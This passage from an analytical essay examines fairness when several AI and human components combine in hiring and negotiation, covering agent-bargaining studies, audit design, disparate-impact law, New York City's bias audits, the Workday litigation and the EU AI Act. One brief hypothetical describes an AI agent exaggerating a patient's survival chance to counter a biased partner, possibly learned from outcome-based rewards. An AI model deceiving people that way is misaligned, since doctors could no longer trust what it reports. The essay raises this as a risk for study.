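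Chaki and colleagues try to prove such a conflict with an example about dividing a cake, but they wrongly assume that the total benefit is largest when the whole cake goes to Alex, who enjoys each extra slice more than the last. Another person, Eli, gains a fixed benefit from any share, so a small enough crumb would give Eli more than Alex would lose. The standards still conflict in general, as the nursing example shows.

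### Local rules that improved the whole

In some models, a rule that applies to only one part of a system makes the whole system fairer. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) starts from a theory of discrimination by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps. In this theory, employers expect fewer qualified people in one group and demand more of its members. Training then benefits that group less, so fewer of its members get trained, which confirms the employers' expectation.

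Ignoring group membership may not solve this. Suppose two groups are equally able, but training is harder for the second because fewer of its members have skilled jobs and can help others train. Half of the first group trains, but only a quarter of the second does. An employer that hires everyone with training and no one else treats equally trained people alike but hires twice as large a share of the first group. The next generation of the second group then has as little help as the last. Hu and Chen say that checks on individual decisions often can't correct bias that sustains itself this way.

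Their remedy divides the labor market into two stages:

1. In a temporary market, firms must hire the same share of workers from each group.
2. Workers build a record of good or bad results, and firms in the permanent market hire whoever has the best record.
3. The share of a group's members who produce good results is the group's reputation. A better reputation makes training cheaper for its next generation.
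4. As the groups' reputations converge, so do their levels of training. Firms then hire equal shares even without the rule, so it can end.

Hu and Chen show that the permanent market settles into a state where the same share of each group does well. Under certain conditions, this state also leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than they would be under the unequal results of the two unrestricted hiring strategies they consider.

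The rule is local because it applies at one stage, but every firm in the temporary market has to follow it. If only one firm did, it would change a group's reputation only in proportion to the number of people it hired. The result also requires that hiring can make training easier. If training is harder mainly because of worse schools, equal hiring may help much less. The model is closer to Rawls's view than to the idea that one fair participant can correct a market, since it changes the rules for everyone and then leaves firms free to choose.

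Research on learning agents provides an example in which a single participant was enough. In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five agents in simple video games. Their fair agents maximized

own reward − α × (average shortfall behind the others) − β × (average lead over the others),

where α and β set how much an agent dislikes being behind or ahead. In one game, the agents gathered apples, which grew back only if the group left enough of them in place. Ordinary agents took too many, and the supply collapsed. One agent that disliked being behind was enough to improve the result for the whole group.

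That agent could give up a small amount of its own reward to fine another agent a much larger amount, and it learned to fine those who took too much. The fines reduced what the others gained from overharvesting. The employer in the advertising example has no such power over the shop. In a second game, agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, and a dislike of being ahead helped more than a dislike of being behind. Which kind of fairness works therefore depends on the problem, and an agent that punishes others for having more could do harm when they have more for a legitimate reason.

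More recent work trains language models directly on a shared goal. In *Learning to Negotiate*, a 2026 study discussed by Chaki and colleagues, Anantaprayoon and colleagues had two agents based on the same model negotiate over invented moral dilemmas and rewarded them for advancing a collective aim. This training may teach agents to work well with copies of themselves, but the study doesn't show how they would deal with a partner that has a different aim, like the biased agent in the hospital.

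### When one side has the better agent

Another problem arises when people send agents to bargain for them. Suppose a seller would accept any price above $100 and a buyer would pay up to $140, so a deal creates $40 of value for them to share. If the buyer's agent is much more capable, it may settle at $110 and leave the seller with a quarter of the value, even though neither agent lied and both users agreed to the deal.

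An agent's ability does seem to matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, compares language-model agents with a theoretical benchmark in which rational bargainers agree within two rounds. More capable models realized more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. This result concerns the total gain as well as how it is divided, so two capable agents could leave both users better off, but users who can't afford a capable agent may do worse.

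Agents may be worse at exploiting an advantage than people fear. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information early and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for something valuable in return. Opening offers largely determined the final agreement, so a user could lose out because the other agent opened with a more extreme number, even if neither agent was trying to exploit anyone.

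*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested agents in strong and weak bargaining positions, where a strong position meant having a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time. The models largely ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened very high, at $235,000 for the GPT-4.1 models, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. This could accidentally protect people with few alternatives, but newer models may learn to use their advantages, which would remove the protection.

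Training one agent to be fair can put it in conflict with its user. If the buyer's agent insisted on an equal split, its user would pay $120 instead of $110 on every such deal and might switch to a competitor's agent. A seller's agent that split the value equally would gain nothing by doing so when it met a tougher buyer. A marketplace could avoid this by setting the same rule for both sides, for example by giving everyone access to an equally capable agent or by proposing a price itself.

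The inequality can also build up, because people who get better deals can afford better agents, which get them still better deals. Rawls described this kind of erosion, which can happen even when every negotiation is honest.

### Fair conduct or a fair result

A developer could train an agent either to behave fairly itself or to make the overall result fair. Fair behavior is easier to teach and check because the developer doesn't need to know what other systems will do. For example, the developer can show the agent the same case twice with only a person's gender changed, or penalize it for lying in a negotiation. But an agent that passes every such test can still contribute to an unfair result.

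An agent that aims at a fair result faces the same difficulties as the employer did with Ruth and Dan. It needs to know what the other systems are doing, and it may have to treat equally suited people differently. Someone must also decide which outcome matters and who counts as similar. The agent may learn little from a reward based on the final result, because that result depends mostly on decisions by others.

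Several agents with this aim can also overcorrect. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of equally qualified men and women, but a shortlist of 100 has 60 men and 40 women. Two agents review it separately, and each requests that ten women replace ten men. Either request alone would balance the shortlist, but if the company carries out both, the shortlist will have 40 men and 60 women.

The aim can also conflict with fair conduct. An agent in the hospital debate could counter a biased partner by exaggerating a patient's chance of survival. Training could encourage this if the reward depended only on the final division. The division might then be fairer, but doctors could no longer rely on what the agent told them.

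Rawls's division of labor suggests that whoever sets the rules should be responsible for the result, while participants are responsible for their own conduct. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also argued that individuals have a duty to comply with just institutions and to help establish them where they don't exist, at least when doing so isn't much of a burden. A similar duty would require an AI agent to do more than act fairly itself, but not to repair the whole system alone.

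The employer's agent would keep bidding equally on Ruth and Dan, and would report to the platform that the advertisement reaches them at different rates. It would also accept a fair rule for allocating the space, even if the employer reached fewer people under it. The platform could then correct the difference with a rule that applies to every advertiser, and the employer wouldn't have to guess how the shop will bid.

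## What law and audits measure: the part or the whole

A platform can correct an unequal result only if somebody measures it, and the measurement depends on which stages of the process the auditor includes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a city are qualified for a job. The employer's advertisement reaches 600 of the men and 400 of the women. Half of the people who see it apply, half of the applicants get an interview, and one in five interviewees gets an offer, so 30 men and 20 women get offers. An auditor who starts with the applicants finds that 10% of each group got an offer, an impact ratio of 1. An auditor who starts with everyone qualified finds rates of 3% and 2%, a ratio of 0.67.

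The two auditors disagree about which decisions belong to the system. An auditor must also decide which outcome to count and which people to pool. In the pymetrics data, for example, the pooled results met the four-fifths rule for every racial group, but the results for many individual positions did not.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, leave some room for judgment. A small gap in selection rates can count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying, and a large gap may not count if special recruiting drew an unusual pool of applicants. Neither provision clearly fits an employer whose job advertisement reached fewer women because a shop outbid it for ad space.

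### Auditing the whole system

An audit of a whole hiring system could follow five steps:

1. Map the components. List every decision between the person and the final result, including those that an advertising platform or vendor makes, and record how they combine.
2. Name the salient outcome, such as a job offer, and decide which people count as similar for that outcome.
3. Follow the same people through, with one identifier for each person from first contact to final result.
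4. Measure each stage among the people who reached it, and measure the final result among everyone who started.
5. Test the subgroups that other components target. If a shop bids heavily for mothers of young children, check how many of them see the job advertisement, even if the employer's own model ignores parenthood.

Following the same people through every component matters because separate totals can hide how the components interact. Suppose applicants must pass both a résumé screen and a test, and an auditor who runs each one on all applicants finds that it passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both, half of the men get through. If the two results are unrelated for women, only a quarter of the women do. The impact ratio is then 1 for each component but 0.5 for the combined system.

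To find the cause of a gap, the auditor can change one component and rerun the process, if the components are software and the employer has kept their inputs. If people make the decisions, the employer has to run an experiment. To test subgroups such as parents, the auditor may need a separate voluntary survey. The audit goes out of date when anyone replaces a component.

### A fair total with an unfair test

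The Uniform Guidelines look first at the total selection process for a job. If that process has an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component. Otherwise, under the "bottom line" approach, federal agencies usually won't take action over a single component or ask the employer to examine the components. The agencies make exceptions, for instance when courts have found that a requirement such as a minimum height is unrelated to similar jobs.

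In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court decided whether fair overall results protect an employer from a lawsuit by people whom one component excluded. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, concerns a state agency that required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. Four Black employees who failed the test had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years.

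| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state had already set the passing score at 65, apparently to reduce the test's effect on Black candidates. It made the promotions more than a year after the four employees sued and about a month before the trial. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action program, a description the state disputed. Black candidates who passed were about two and a half times as likely to be promoted as white candidates who passed, which more than offset the gap on the test.

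The Court ruled 5–4 that this result was no defense. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, protects "any individual" from practices that take away employment opportunities. The 22 Black candidates who failed gained nothing when the state promoted 11 others. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required. The Court also said that the bottom-line approach describes only how agencies use their discretion, so it doesn't stop an excluded person from suing.

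Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the employees had used group figures to show that the test was discriminatory, the state should have been able to answer with group figures for the whole process. In effect, the dissenters thought the outcome that mattered was the group's promotion rate, while the majority thought it was each person's opportunity to compete. The majority's view seems better suited to a pass-fail test at the start of a process, because a preference at a later stage can't help people the test has already eliminated.

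### Fair parts with an unfair total

*Teal* protects people against an unfair part of a fair whole. It doesn't settle the reverse case, such as the three-stage process in which every stage had an impact ratio of 0.85 and the whole process had one of 0.61. Under the Guidelines, an employer with that overall ratio should examine the components of its process, but would find that each one meets the four-fifths rule.

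A plaintiff would face a related difficulty in claiming disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice falls more harshly on one group. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, but an employer with records for each stage can usually separate them.

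In the three-stage example, with 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap in offers is about 3.2 times its standard error, while the gaps at the three stages are about 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 times theirs. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so the plaintiff could prove the overall disparity more easily than the contribution of the interviews.

Unfairness caused by competition between advertisers is even harder to address through law. The employer bid fairly, and the shop that outbid it wasn't hiring anyone. Only the platform could have arranged the auction differently, but it is not the employer.

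### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281), as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports. The EEOC then told its staff to close all disparate-impact complaints by late September 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*. In June and July 2026, the Transportation and Labor departments removed disparate impact from their rules for recipients of federal funding, as Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* describes.

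On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, the office believes plaintiffs must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not the employer's other practices. If courts adopted that test strictly, a disparity that arises only from a combination of practices would be very hard to challenge. But the opinion doesn't bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII.

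The EEOC's own withdrawal of the Guidelines was still pending in late November, according to Jackson Lewis' *We Get Contracting* (2026). A separate EEOC proposal could do more to prevent audits, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a component or the whole system without applicants' demographic data. The proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed to compare selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to end the EEOC's annual workforce reports, it could remove the main federal requirement to collect that data, according to National Law Review.

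Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions or using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### New York City's bias audits

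New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the employer must also publish a summary with impact ratios by race or ethnicity and by sex, and that penalties start at $500. The required ratios don't cover age or disability.

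*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave equal weight to the scores of three tools could therefore argue that the law covers none of them, even if together they decided who got an interview.

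The law doesn't specify how much an audit of a covered tool should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the audit could cover the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. An auditor can therefore meet the requirement without examining the interviews and offers that follow the tool's use.

For tools that give scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit gives an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women is 0.25. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) found that this measure can also underestimate bias in real recruitment data.

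An audit can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Under the city's rules, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. A new customer can therefore publish reassuring ratios that come entirely from other companies' applicants and jobs. Relying on pooled data is reasonable before first use, when no other real data exist, but the ratios are weak evidence of how the tool will work for that employer.

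*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. We can't tell from that number how many employers broke the law, because some may have decided that their tools weren't covered. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, examined published audits and found problems with data reliability, the groups included and the required measures. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have a commercial interest in better audits.

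In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported significant gaps in the city's enforcement. The responsible agency has since gained a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Even if the law were perfectly enforced, it wouldn't require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published figure could support a claim under state law.

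### Who answers for a shared decision

A vendor may supply the score and an employer set the cut-off, so each can attribute a rejection to the other. Two lawsuits test this division, one against a vendor and the other against an employer.

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* is the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' "agent". She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims.

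In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed a nationwide collective action over age discrimination to proceed. Workday estimated that its tools had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List*. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that a June 2026 ruling allowed claims under California law even from people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026, and the court has set a hearing for March 9, 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

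Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants. If customers use the tools in very different ways, the plaintiffs will probably find it harder to show that one practice harmed them all.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If an applicant had that chance of an offer each time and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. With a 2% chance of an offer each time, it would be 13%. An auditor would need to know how similar applicants fared at the same employers, and whether Workday's tool or a person made each decision.

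In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, the defendant is the employer. Arshon Harper, who represents himself, says Sirius XM rejected him for about 150 positions after its screening tool, iCIMS, scored applicants on data that can stand in for race, such as schools, zip codes and work history. He alleges both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, with no ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *Harper v. Sirius XM*. Because one company made all the decisions, records for the whole process should be easier to obtain in this case.

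A law firm argues on Mondaq that the pymetrics study strengthens such cases by isolating the algorithm's effect. That overstates the study's value to these plaintiffs, because the study examined another vendor's models and recorded their recommendations, not the employers' final decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the employer. The provider must manage risks, examine the system's data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For hiring systems, providers check their own compliance. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell candidates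 that it is in use.

The Act has few requirements about how AI systems interact. Providers must describe in their technical documentation how a system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable, and must analyze that interaction in their monitoring after sale "where relevant". The Act sets no fairness standard for the joint result. Providers also can't do much analysis unless their customers share data about the other components. Public bodies must assess how the process in which they use a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, but most private employers have no such duty.

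The Act as adopted would have applied these duties to hiring systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### Choosing what to audit

Regulators favor component audits for good reasons. A vendor can test a model before selling it, and many customers can use the result. If the audit finds a problem, it is clear who can fix the model. The vendor also has the data, whereas an auditor of the whole process needs records from several companies that may not want to share them.

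Component audits also need fewer applicants than system audits. Suppose 40% of men and 32% of women pass the first stage, an impact ratio of 0.8. An auditor needs about 560 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. If job offers have the same ratio, at rates of 1% and 0.8%, the auditor needs about 35,000 of each. Few positions attract that many applicants, so a system auditor usually has to pool positions, which can hide gaps at individual ones.

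But a cheaper audit doesn't help if the unfairness comes from how the components combine. The employer is usually best placed to check for this, because it chooses the tools, sets the cut-offs and knows who gets the job. It can start with the components that reject the most people and follow a sample of applicants through to the hiring decision. Vendors could make this easier by publishing results for each type of job and for several cut-offs, instead of one pooled ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds reviews of governance and risk to the statistical test. These reviews could cover who is responsible for checking the combined result.

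Even an audit of one employer's whole process can't detect systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues could measure it only because pymetrics gave them access to its records, and that access ended in December 2025. They recommend that policymakers create new ways for independent researchers to obtain such data.
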